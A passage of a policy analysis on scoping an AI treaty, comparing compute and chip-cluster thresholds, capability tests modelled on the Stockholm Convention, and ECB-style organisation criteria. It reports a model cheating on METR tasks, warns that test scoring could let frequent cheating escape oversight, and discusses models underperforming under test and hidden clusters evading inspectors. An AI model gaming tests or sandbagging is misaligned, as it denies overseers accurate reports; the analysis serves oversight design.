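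In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls for "hard limits, and as unambiguous as possible" because each rival state needs assurance that the others are not cheating. He thinks that caps on training and on how fast anyone runs a model could probably prevent a runaway superintelligence, though he accepts that some powerful and dangerous systems might still fit under them. This is a good argument for having a fixed number, but it would support a number ten times lower equally well.

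The proposals also differ in what they are trying to stop. Scher and colleagues want to hold AI below the level that developers had already reached in 2025, while Aguirre would allow a good deal of further progress, and no calculation could settle that disagreement. Developers may soon be able to exceed even the higher limits. Belfield thought that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 200 times Aguirre's cap, would be possible by 2030. For the lower limits, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed a threshold of this kind by the end of 2028.

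### Counting chips

An inspector can count chips in one visit more easily than check a limit on total operations, which depends on what a developer does over several months. The MIRI draft therefore adds a second criterion, the covered chip cluster, which is any connected set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. A set also qualifies if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s, because a developer might otherwise avoid the criterion by linking many slow chips with large memories. Every covered cluster would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

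Chips count as connected if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on one job. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would form a covered cluster if they were in the same building, but two would not, because a cluster must have more than 16 H100s to be covered. The draft forbids owners to split up a cluster or move chips between sites to avoid the threshold. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Ordinary internet connections are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so people with a few gaming computers at home would not form a cluster by accident.

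The draft's cluster limit determines how quickly a cluster within it can reach the training limits. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At a realistic utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved) of 40%, the cluster runs at 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It then needs about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach the prohibition limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic, and get 7.3 days and two years.

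On either set of assumptions, someone with undeclared chips could carry out a run that ought to be monitored. The authors concede this, but rely on prohibited runs being impractically slow on so few chips. Their limit on further training, 10²³ FLOP, is easier to reach. A cluster of 16 H100s would reach it in about six months at 40% utilisation, or in 73 days on the authors' own assumptions. A group could therefore download a powerful open model and retrain it up to the prohibited level without owning enough chips to declare. Lowering the cluster limit to eight H100-equivalents, which the authors mention as a possible revision, would double these times.

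Cluster criteria have been used in law before. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required reports on clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second with links above 100 gigabits per second, as Ansari (2026) describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That is the speed of roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The MIRI limit is about 6,000 times lower than the order's, so it would also cover many university departments and companies that use AI chips for weather forecasts or drug research. They would have to declare their chips and accept monitoring even if they never trained a general-purpose model.

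### Which clusters inspectors could find

Declarations help only if a state that hides its chips runs a real risk of discovery. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most facilities with about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to hide them. Detection becomes much less reliable below that size.

Large facilities are easier to detect than small ones mainly because of their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and gives off the same amount as heat, which usually takes large cooling towers or water chillers to remove. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have such equipment, so the facility stands out in satellite images. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the owner can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. With 100, the whole installation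 fits inside a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres, unlike most offices and shops, draw the same power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check one by one. For data centres above 0.1 megawatts, the power that 100 H100-equivalents draw, the corresponding estimate is between 10,000 and 30,000.

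How much a hidden cluster matters depends on the limit it would have to break. The next table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's detection findings with the time each cluster would need at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Detection if nobody hides the facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years | No distinctive signs outside |
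| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years | Hard to tell from ordinary buildings |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years | Mostly detectable |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | Hard to miss |

A cluster of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed Scher and colleagues' limit in a month but would need 80 years to exceed Aguirre's. A higher limit is therefore much easier to verify, though it permits more dangerous models. An oversight body would have to rely more on sources other than satellites to verify a lower limit.

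Scher and colleagues expect investigators to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. For small clusters they would rely on national authorities, which can demand declarations, go through sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and protect whistleblowers. These methods could work in a country whose government wants to find the chips, but not in one whose government is hiding them.

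Chips that have not yet been made are easier to control than chips already sold. Few factories can make them, so Koopmanschap and Barten think an oversight body could follow each new chip from production to a monitored building. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster would then contain at most that many chips, though nobody has shown that one exists.

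The figure of 10,000 is also somewhat uncertain. It comes largely from one open study that used a computer program to search satellite images for data centres. The program found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding data centres, but a state that tried to hide one might also be better at avoiding detection than the owners of those facilities, who had no reason to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though those near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

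### What counts as training compute

The formula C = 6ND describes pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. For years, pre-training accounted for nearly all training compute. Developers now use much more compute in later stages than they used to, and any treaty would have to state which operations in those stages count.

**Reinforcement learning** is the largest of these stages for many recent models. The model writes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts and its developer trains it on the best 2 trillion. Writing the attempts takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the training takes another 4.8 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.28 × 10²⁵ exceeds a 10²⁵ threshold, but the stage stays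 below it if the rule counts only the operations that change the model.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model, often for a narrow purpose. *Keep the Future Human* adds the compute used for fine-tuning to that of the original model. A student who fine-tuned the 400-billion-parameter model on a single computer would then have a model counted at more than 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the licensing threshold. The MIRI draft avoids this by setting a separate, lower limit for further training and counting only the new operations. An oversight body using this method would have to add up successive rounds of training, because a developer could otherwise stay under the limit by splitting a large change into ten small ones.

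**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of another. A small model with 8 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below every prohibition limit in the first table. If the 400-billion-parameter model produced those tokens, the small model may have acquired much of the larger model's ability. Aguirre would count the training of both models, a total of about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 50 times more. His rule is harder to evade, but it requires information that the developer may not have. A company that buys synthetic data (model-written text) may not know which model wrote it or how much compute was used to train that model.

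The proposals also differ on whether to count the compute used in **discarded experiments**. Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. Aguirre would leave out versions that people reject on their own judgement, while the MIRI definition of a training run includes large automated searches for the best settings. Two honest developers could therefore report very different totals for the same project if they followed different treaties.

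A training threshold does not count **compute at use**. Many models now work through a problem at length before they answer, and they tend to do better with more time. The 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes, so an answer with 100,000 tokens of working takes 100 times as much compute as one with 1,000. Given enough compute at use, a model just below the training threshold could outperform one just above it. Aguirre tries to address this with a cap on running speed. Scher and colleagues mention the trend toward more compute at use as a threat to their own plan, which focuses on training.

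These changes can weaken the link between compute and ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier, less capable GPT-4.5, because it had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. A threshold set between the two amounts of compute would have covered only GPT-4.5. Epoch did not take this as evidence that scale had stopped mattering, since it expected later models to use more compute again.

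Ansari found that the EU, the United States under the 2023 order and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures from developers, with no independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies keep useful billing records, and software can recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use. In tests with cooperating users, the software was about 95% accurate, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer who disguises the work.

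A meter on the chip would be more reliable. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers built them to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's internal software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop a secure version. It would then take about four more years for enough of the world's chips to have one. A treaty signed in 2027 might therefore have to operate without these meters into the 2030s.

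### A filter for further checks

Supporters of compute thresholds can answer many of these objections well by pointing out that compute was never meant to measure danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve closer attention, but should not decide from compute alone what precautions a developer has to take. Pistillo and colleagues likewise treat a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny, and want every threshold to come with a procedure for updating it.

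When a compute threshold is used only as a filter to decide which models get tested, including a harmless model is a less serious error than missing a dangerous one. If the filter includes a harmless weather model, the developer fills in a form, someone tests the model, and no further oversight follows. The threshold can therefore be set low enough to include both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But nobody tests the models it misses. A threshold low enough to include the distilled model with 8 billion parameters would also include a great many ordinary projects. The only way to avoid choosing between missing that model and including those projects would be for the developer to report where its training data came from.

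The argument also gives little support to the prohibition limits in the four proposals. If a treaty bans every training run above 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, compute decides the outcome and no later test can correct mistakes. Scher and colleagues would let the oversight body make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. They defend the rest of the ban by arguing that a test after training could come too late. That may convince governments that share their estimate of the danger, but any others would be giving up valuable models because of a number that its proposers call a best guess.

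The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts in the second half of 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, and found them divided over the role of training compute. They generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, and more than one group to help set them. Doubts about compute have probably grown since, because the survey took place before the shift towards reinforcement learning had gone very far.

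Belfield's plan relies on compute throughout, and he listed the developments that would undermine it, including a breakdown in the link between scale and performance, large improvements in algorithms, and better methods for training across many separate sites. The improvements in algorithms are already happening, but compute caps might slow them because researchers need compute to discover new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that caps of around 10²⁴ FLOP or 1,000 H100s could slow them by 2028. Both figures are far below what frontier developers used in 2025.

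Al Ramiah and colleagues propose using capability tests to keep the threshold current. When a new model matches the previous best score with less compute, the oversight body would lower the threshold in proportion. If the new model needed only a third as much, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The threshold would still cover the right models, but each reduction would also let smaller clusters reach it in the same time. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about ten months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and a little over three months to reach 3.3 × 10²⁴. After a few such reductions, the threshold would apply to runs that fit inside buildings that, on Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence, inspectors have little chance of finding.

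## Tests of dangerous properties, from pollutants to AI capabilities

A compute threshold measures what a developer puts into a model, so it can miss a small model that has learned from a larger one. Governments could instead test models for the abilities that make them dangerous. They already do something similar with chemicals under the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, which took effect in 2004. Its members must eliminate or restrict poisons that stay in the environment for a long time, build up in animals and travel across borders. The treaty started with twelve substances, including the insecticide DDT, and has a procedure for adding others based on their tested properties.

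### Screening a chemical

Any member of the Stockholm Convention can nominate a chemical, and must submit evidence on four properties. Annex D of the treaty, *Information Requirements and Screening Criteria*, gives numerical values for three of them, along with alternatives to those values.

| Property | Numerical test | Other evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment | Evidence that the chemical is otherwise persistent enough to consider |
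| Bioaccumulation | Bioconcentration factor above 5,000 in aquatic species or, without such data, a log Kow above 5 | High accumulation in other species, high toxicity, or measurements in wildlife |
| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, if the chemical travels largely by air | Measurements far from the source |
| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm to health or the environment, or toxicity data that point to it |

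The half-life is the time in which half of the chemical breaks down. The bioconcentration factor compares the concentration in an animal with the concentration in the water around it. If nobody has measured this factor, scientists can use log Kow, which shows how much more readily a chemical dissolves in octanol than in water. Octanol is an oily alcohol that behaves rather like body fat. A log Kow of 5 means the chemical dissolves 100,000 times more readily in octanol than in water.

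Annex D is partly a fixed rule and partly an open standard. A chemical has to qualify on all four properties, so one that lasts for centuries without harming anything stays off the list. But it does not have to meet the numerical thresholds, because each property can also be established by judgement.

Under the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), a committee of experts put forward by governments applies the criteria to a nominated chemical "in a flexible and transparent way". If the chemical meets them, the committee writes a risk profile summarizing what scientists know about its production, spread and effects. It then decides whether the chemical's long-range spread is likely to cause enough harm to justify global action. A lack of full scientific certainty cannot stop the nomination at this point. The committee then studies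 possible controls and their costs, and recommends whether to list the chemical. If its members cannot agree, they can adopt a recommendation by a two-thirds vote.

The treaty's members make the final decision on adding a chemical at their conference. If all attempts at consensus fail, a three-quarters majority is enough. Changing the screening criteria in Annex D, however, always requires consensus.

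A state in the minority can also refuse a new listing within a year of the UN's formal notice. When joining, a state can declare that no new listing will bind it until it ratifies that listing. The University of Oregon's *Amendments to Annexes A, B and C to the Stockholm Convention* names 20 countries that have made this declaration, including China, India, Russia, Canada and Australia. South Korea has also made it, and accepted a group of amendments in April 2026 that took effect there three months later, according to the United Nations' *Republic of Korea* (2026).

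Even governments that favour strict controls use the right to refuse a listing. In 2023 the conference listed UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight. The EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and Ethiopia declined the listing, according to a United Nations notice (2025). Several of these countries were waiting for aircraft that contained UV-328, and the listing could have put them in breach of the treaty. In 2025 the conference reopened the decision and added an exemption for aircraft, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). Many delegates insisted that this should not become a precedent.

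### Chlorpyrifos, from nomination to listing

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide used on crops and against termites in buildings. The EU, which had already banned it in farming, nominated it in June 2021 for listing under the Stockholm Convention. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee agreed that it met the screening criteria, but the measurements in the committee's *Risk profile for chlorpyrifos* (2023) depended heavily on the conditions of each test.

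The half-life of chlorpyrifos in laboratory soils ranged from 6 to 224 days, with results on both sides of the six-month threshold. It broke down more slowly in cold or dry soil. At the heavy doses that builders use against termites, its half-life reached 1,576 days, perhaps because those doses poison the microbes that would otherwise consume it. Governments in a hot country and in the Arctic could fairly disagree about whether the chemical disappears quickly from their soil. The committee concluded that chlorpyrifos was persistent enough "in some environments".

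Fish studies of bioaccumulation generally found factors between 1,000 and 2,000, well below the threshold of 5,000, although one study of zebrafish embryos found 6,918. The chemical's log Kow was close to the threshold of 5. Annex D allows the committee to consider toxicity, and the committee reasoned that the chemical is so toxic that even moderate accumulation could be harmful.

The evidence on transport was the most contradictory. Computer models gave chlorpyrifos vapour a half-life in air of between 1.4 and 14 hours, below the two-day threshold in Annex D, and predicted that it would travel no more than about 276 kilometres. But researchers had found it in the air of Antarctica and in Arctic caribou, seals and polar bears. One explanation is that chlorpyrifos clings to airborne particles, which protect it from breaking down. The committee rightly gave the field measurements more weight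 than the models, because the chemical's presence in Arctic animals clearly showed that it had travelled.

Although the chemical had passed the screening, the committee still could not agree in 2022 that global action was justified, so it postponed its decision and asked for more information about harm in remote places. It adopted the risk profile in October 2023 and later recommended listing the chemical with exemptions.

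At the conference of 28 April to 9 May 2025, members agreed to list chlorpyrifos for elimination, but many asked for exemptions beyond those the committee had reviewed. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that some delegates objected that this bypassed the scientific review, while many others cited food security and a lack of proven alternatives. Down To Earth counted 22 exemptions in the final list in *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*. They cover pests on 18 crops and four other uses, such as killing locusts and cattle ticks. According to AgriBusiness Global's *India*, the exemptions last five years, and India's pesticide manufacturers, with their government's support, had led the opposition to a ban.

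The UN sent out formal notice of the listing, *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), on 16 December 2025. States can refuse the listing until 16 December 2026, so in early December 2026, almost five and a half years after the nomination, it is not yet generally in force. The committee assumes that the largest producers are China and India, two of the countries that a new listing binds only if they ratify it.

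An AI treaty could adopt the open alternatives to the numerical criteria, which let a committee act on good evidence that the drafters did not foresee. The timetable would be too slow for AI, because a model nominated in June 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, would still not be restricted.

### From a harm to a pass mark

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models refers to capability thresholds without defining any, so negotiators would have to define them. They would start by choosing a harm, such as cyberattacks that shut down hospitals. This is narrower than "cyber risk" and excludes models that only write convincing spam.

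Next, the negotiators have to define the ability that would make the harm more likely. A model that explains how hospital networks work could help an attacker, but textbooks already provide that help. The negotiators might therefore define the ability as breaking into a well-defended hospital network and disabling its main systems without human help. The condition "without human help" would exclude a model that needs an expert to correct it twice during an attack, even though that model might let one expert do the work of ten.

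Testers cannot attack real hospitals, so they build imitation networks, cut them off from the internet and tell the model to break in. The imitation has to be realistic, because the model may look more dangerous than it is if no security staff are watching for intruders, or harmless if the tools in the network do not work properly.

A test for a dangerous capability needs a pass mark, the success rate at which a model counts as having the capability. A low success rate can be more dangerous than it sounds, because an attacker can run a model many times. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one success. For a harm that needs only one success, 5% could be a reasonable pass mark, or even too high.

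An oversight rule based on test results needs a provision for uncertain results. Suppose the pass mark is a 5% success rate and a model fails all 20 attempts. This is weak evidence that the model is below the mark, because a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time. Sixty straight failures would be much stronger evidence, since the same model would produce them less than 5% of the time. A rule that covers a model only after it passes the test would exempt this one in both cases. A rule that covers a model until there is strong evidence against coverage would keep it under oversight after 20 failures and exempt it after 60. The choice between these rules can matter as much as the pass mark. It also affects who wants more testing, because under the first rule a developer has every reason to stop after 20 failures.

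Pollutant screening has the same structure, but chemists have the advantage of using the same half-life test for thousands of substances. The hospital test covers one ability, and a treaty on bioweapons or loss of human control would need other tests, each with its own experts and its own arguments over how realistic it is.

### Developers' own thresholds

AI companies wrote the most developed capability thresholds to decide on their own precautions. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for cyber capability. A model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack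 on such targets when given a general goal. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development too.

These definitions follow the first two steps of the hospital example but contain no pass mark. Because they use words such as "many" and "reasonably", the company decides which results are good enough. This makes the definitions more like the judgement-based routes in Annex D than its numerical ones.

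In 2026, OpenAI took precautions when it was unsure which level a model had reached. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cyber capability as a precaution, according to the model's system card (the safety report published with it). On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level, and it began a limited release two days later.

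If an international body had used the same level as its scope criterion, the start of its oversight would have depended on how it treated uncertain results. Oversight would have begun by 7 August if the rule covered models whose developers could not rule out the ability, but not until 1 September if it required a positive finding. The later date would have left inspectors two days before the release began. OpenAI's precaution was sensible, but it was voluntary, and a competitor with the same results could have waited for firmer evidence.

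Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers models that can help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

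Both findings can be true, since a model may speed up a skilled team's work without enabling it to make an entirely new kind of weapon. An outside body would still want to know where "significant" help with ordinary work becomes help with a novel weapon. Testers can't make the weapon to find out, so they have to infer the answer from safer tasks and experts' opinions. A cautious government could conclude from the same evidence that Mythos 5 was above the threshold.

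Another weakness of the companies' thresholds as models for a treaty is that each company writes its own, judges its own products and can change the text, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it rewrote its whole policy. This lets a developer adapt quickly when new dangers appear, whereas states would need consensus to alter Annex D. But other governments could not rely on a threshold that the company under examination can change.

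### One model, several results

Even if a treaty specified the ability and the pass mark precisely, tests of the same model could give different results. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. Models usually do better on short tasks than on long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model works.

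In June 2026 METR published three figures for the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The figure depended on how METR scored cheating, in which the model passed by exploiting the test instead of doing the task properly.

A hypothetical example shows how scoring can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 24 hours. It completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if those attempts are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so it is below 24 hours under the first method and above 24 hours under the other two.

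METR's actual readings for GPT-5.6 Sol also fall on both sides of a hypothetical legal limit of 24 hours. The 11.3-hour reading is less than half the limit, so the developer would have no obligations. The 71-hour reading is almost three times the limit, and the reading of more than 270 hours is over eleven times the limit. A government could defend any of these results by choosing the scoring method that produces it, and it would probably choose the one that suited its own developers.

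The strictest scoring shortens a model's measured horizon every time it cheats. If that horizon decides which models fall under oversight, this scoring rewards cheating, because a model that broke the rules more often could look less capable and escape scrutiny. Counting every instance of cheating as success can overstate capability, because a trick that works on a test program may be useless for real work. An oversight body might do better to base the horizon on honest results and treat frequent cheating as a separate reason to examine the model.

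The 24-hour limit is itself a problem, because METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The readings of 71 and 270 hours are even further outside that range. Adding longer tasks would help, but it would be expensive. If a new test had 50 tasks of 24 hours and three people did each one for comparison, the testers would have to pay for 3,600 hours of skilled work before testing any models.

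Results also depend, sometimes heavily, on the software around the model, which testers call a harness. It passes the task to the model, carries out the model's actions and manages how much of the earlier work the model can see. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. On the day GPT-6 Astra was released, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working record. If a law set a threshold of 80% on ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness would determine whether Astra reached it.

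ARC Prize treats the standard score as the fair one for comparing companies, because every model gets the same software, or harness. A safety body, however, needs to know what someone could do with the model, and a capable attacker would use the best harness available. The 99.9% is therefore more informative for a safety body, although solving unfamiliar games is not in itself a measure of danger. Testers who use only a standard harness will tend to underestimate a model, and anyone can later improve the harness without retraining the model.

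Safeguards raise the same issue. If testers examine a version that refuses harmful requests, they learn about its refusals and very little about its abilities. For this reason, Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5 concerned the model without safeguards. A treaty would therefore have to specify the version of the model, the tools, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating, along with the pass mark. It would also have to allow for better tools, or testers would go on using the harness that negotiators knew when they signed.

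### Access before coverage

Using capability tests to decide which unreleased models a treaty covers is circular. An outside body can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access, but the developer has to give access only if the treaty covers the model, and nobody knows that until somebody tests the model.

Dangerous properties are easier to test for in chemicals than in AI models because pollutants leave traces. Researchers found chlorpyrifos in Arctic animals without needing its manufacturers' permission. A model on a company's servers leaves no comparable evidence of what it can do. Outsiders can test it after release, but several of the 2026 incidents happened while models were still being evaluated. The Stockholm Convention exempts quantities of a chemical used for laboratory research from its main controls, but AI negotiators could not safely copy that exemption.

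Besides traces in the wild, the committee's evidence on chlorpyrifos included studies that manufacturers had carried out to register the pesticide with national authorities. Companies have to supply such data before anyone has classed their product as a global pollutant. The Stockholm Convention builds on these national systems by requiring members that assess new pesticides or industrial chemicals to regulate them with the aim of preventing new ones that show the properties in Annex D. A manufacturer can therefore face the tests long before its chemical is listed internationally.

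An AI treaty could avoid this circularity in the same way, by imposing a light duty based on a condition that is easy to check and reserving heavier duties for models whose test results indicate danger. For example, it could require every developer above a modest level of training compute to declare its project and submit a standard set of test results. The oversight body could then ask for access to models whose results came close to the threshold. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly sets separate thresholds for declaration and inspection.

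This reply is convincing for developers that follow the rules but weaker for those that do not, because the first results would come from the developer's own tests. Even an honest company can get a reassuring result by testing too little, as the example with 20 attempts showed. The declaration would have to include the number of attempts, the harness and the records of the runs, so that outsiders could tell a weak model from a weak test. The body would also need the right to repeat some tests at random, even when the declared results were far below the threshold. Governments would have to agree in advance to this small intrusion, although most of the models would turn out to be harmless.

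### Behaviour under test

A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. If it performs worse in the test, a dangerous model can look safe even when the developer is honest and the tester competent. A model that breaks into the imitation hospital has shown that it can, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have used poor tools, or the model may behave differently outside the test.

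One reply is to leave a safety margin by starting oversight well below the level that causes concern. If governments worry about models with a time horizon of 24 hours, they could set the legal limit at six hours. All three of METR's readings for GPT-5.6 Sol would then be above the limit, and the dispute over cheating would no longer affect whether the treaty applied. Six hours is also within the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. The margin also gives the body time, because if horizons doubled every four months, a model line would take eight months to go from six hours to 24.

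Lowering the limit to leave a margin for error brings in some systems that don't need oversight. This matters less if crossing the limit leads only to a closer look, as with a compute filter. A margin works only against modest errors. If a model's test score is unrelated to its real ability, lowering the limit from 24 hours to six may not help.

For results that are doubtful rather than merely close, the treaty could presume that the model falls under oversight. The developer would then have to resolve the doubt, which is fair in one respect, because it has the model, the records and the money for further tests. The Stockholm Convention doesn't go this far. It lets a nomination proceed when the scientific evidence is incomplete, but the committee still has to find that serious harm is likely. A year's disagreement over chlorpyrifos showed that doubt can still delay a decision. With a presumption,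 the developer would bear such a delay, because its model would stay under oversight until the doubt was resolved.

Developers could reasonably object if the presumption had no limits. No test can prove that a model lacks an ability under every possible condition, so a body that demanded complete proof could keep any model under oversight forever. The treaty would need to define what makes a result inconclusive, such as too few attempts, missing records or a clear conflict between the test and the model's behaviour elsewhere, and what ends the presumption. In the hospital example, 60 failed attempts with the best available harness could end it, and the model would then leave oversight until the developer changed it or somebody produced new evidence.

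## Size of the organisation, from banks to AI developers

Compute thresholds and capability tests apply to a particular training run or model. A treaty could instead select the organisations that build models and put all their relevant work under oversight. Bank regulators already take this approach. A bank is easy to identify, even though its loans and investments change every day.

### Which banks the European Central Bank supervises

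The European Central Bank (ECB) has been responsible for supervising banks in the euro area since November 2014, under the Single Supervisory Mechanism. Supervisors check that banks can absorb losses and manage their risks. The ECB supervises "significant" banks directly, and national authorities supervise the others day to day. As of 1 January 2026, there were 112 significant institutions and 2,139 less significant ones, according to the ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025).

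According to the ECB's website, a bank counts as less significant unless it meets at least one of the criteria below. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2019) quotes most of them, and the Croatian National Bank's *What makes a bank a significant institution?* (2020) gives the figures for cross-border activity.

| Ground | Test |
|---|---|
| Size | Assets above €30 billion |
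| National economy | Assets above 20% of the country's GDP, unless they are below €5 billion |
| Cross-border activity | Assets above €5 billion, with more than 20% of assets or liabilities across borders |
| Rank | One of the three most significant banks in the country |
| Public aid | Direct aid requested or received from the euro area's rescue funds |

Two banks of the same size can get different results in different countries. In a country with a GDP of €60 billion, the threshold of 20% of GDP is €12 billion, so a bank with assets of €13 billion exceeds it. In Germany, the same bank would be far too small to qualify on that ground. Because of the rank test, the ECB supervises some banks in every participating country, even where all of them are small by European standards.

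The ECB can also designate a bank for direct supervision if the bank meets none of these tests but consistent supervision requires it. This lets the ECB act before a fast-growing bank reaches a threshold. The ECB gives the example of an international group that moves to the euro area and will soon outgrow the size limit. It used this power for Revolut Holdings Europe in Lithuania before the company's assets passed €5 billion and 20% of Lithuanian GDP. It now also uses it for Artea, another Lithuanian bank, which it previously supervised as one of the country's top three.

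A bank takes longer to leave direct supervision than to enter it. According to the Bundesbank's *Single Supervisory Mechanism*, it can leave only after meeting none of the criteria for three consecutive years, so that it does not keep switching between supervisors. An AI treaty could copy this rule, because a developer may spend heavily on one large training run and much less the following year.

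### A safe bank above the threshold

Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a development bank owned by a German state, wanted to stay under German supervision. Its assets exceeded €30 billion, but it argued that it posed little risk because it could not realistically become insolvent.

EU law allows an exception where "particular circumstances" justify treating a large bank as less significant. The ECB's rules define these as specific facts that make it inappropriate to classify the bank as significant, given the aims of the law and the need for consistently high standards. The ECB must interpret the exception strictly and apply it to individual banks, not to whole categories. In the ECB's view, a bank's riskiness does not affect its classification.

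The ECB classified Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg as significant in September 2014 and confirmed this in January 2015 after an internal review. The bank sued and lost in the General Court of the European Union (*Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg ‒ Förderbank v ECB*, 2017). It had argued only that German supervision was sufficient, but to win it would have had to show that German authorities could achieve the law's aims better than the ECB.

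On appeal, the bank argued that it should be enough for national supervision to be at least as effective as the ECB's, and that the stricter test was impossible to meet. The Court of Justice rejected both arguments on 8 May 2019. It held that the ECB did not have to decide in each case whether direct supervision was necessary.

AI developers would probably argue, similarly, that their models are safe or that their own government already checks them. If a treaty followed the Landeskreditbank judgments, neither argument would be enough to exempt them. The oversight body would then not have to argue about danger before it had examined anything. This approach is reasonable when the choice is between two competent supervisors, as it was for the bank, but it would be harder to defend if crossing the threshold brought a ban or a long delay.

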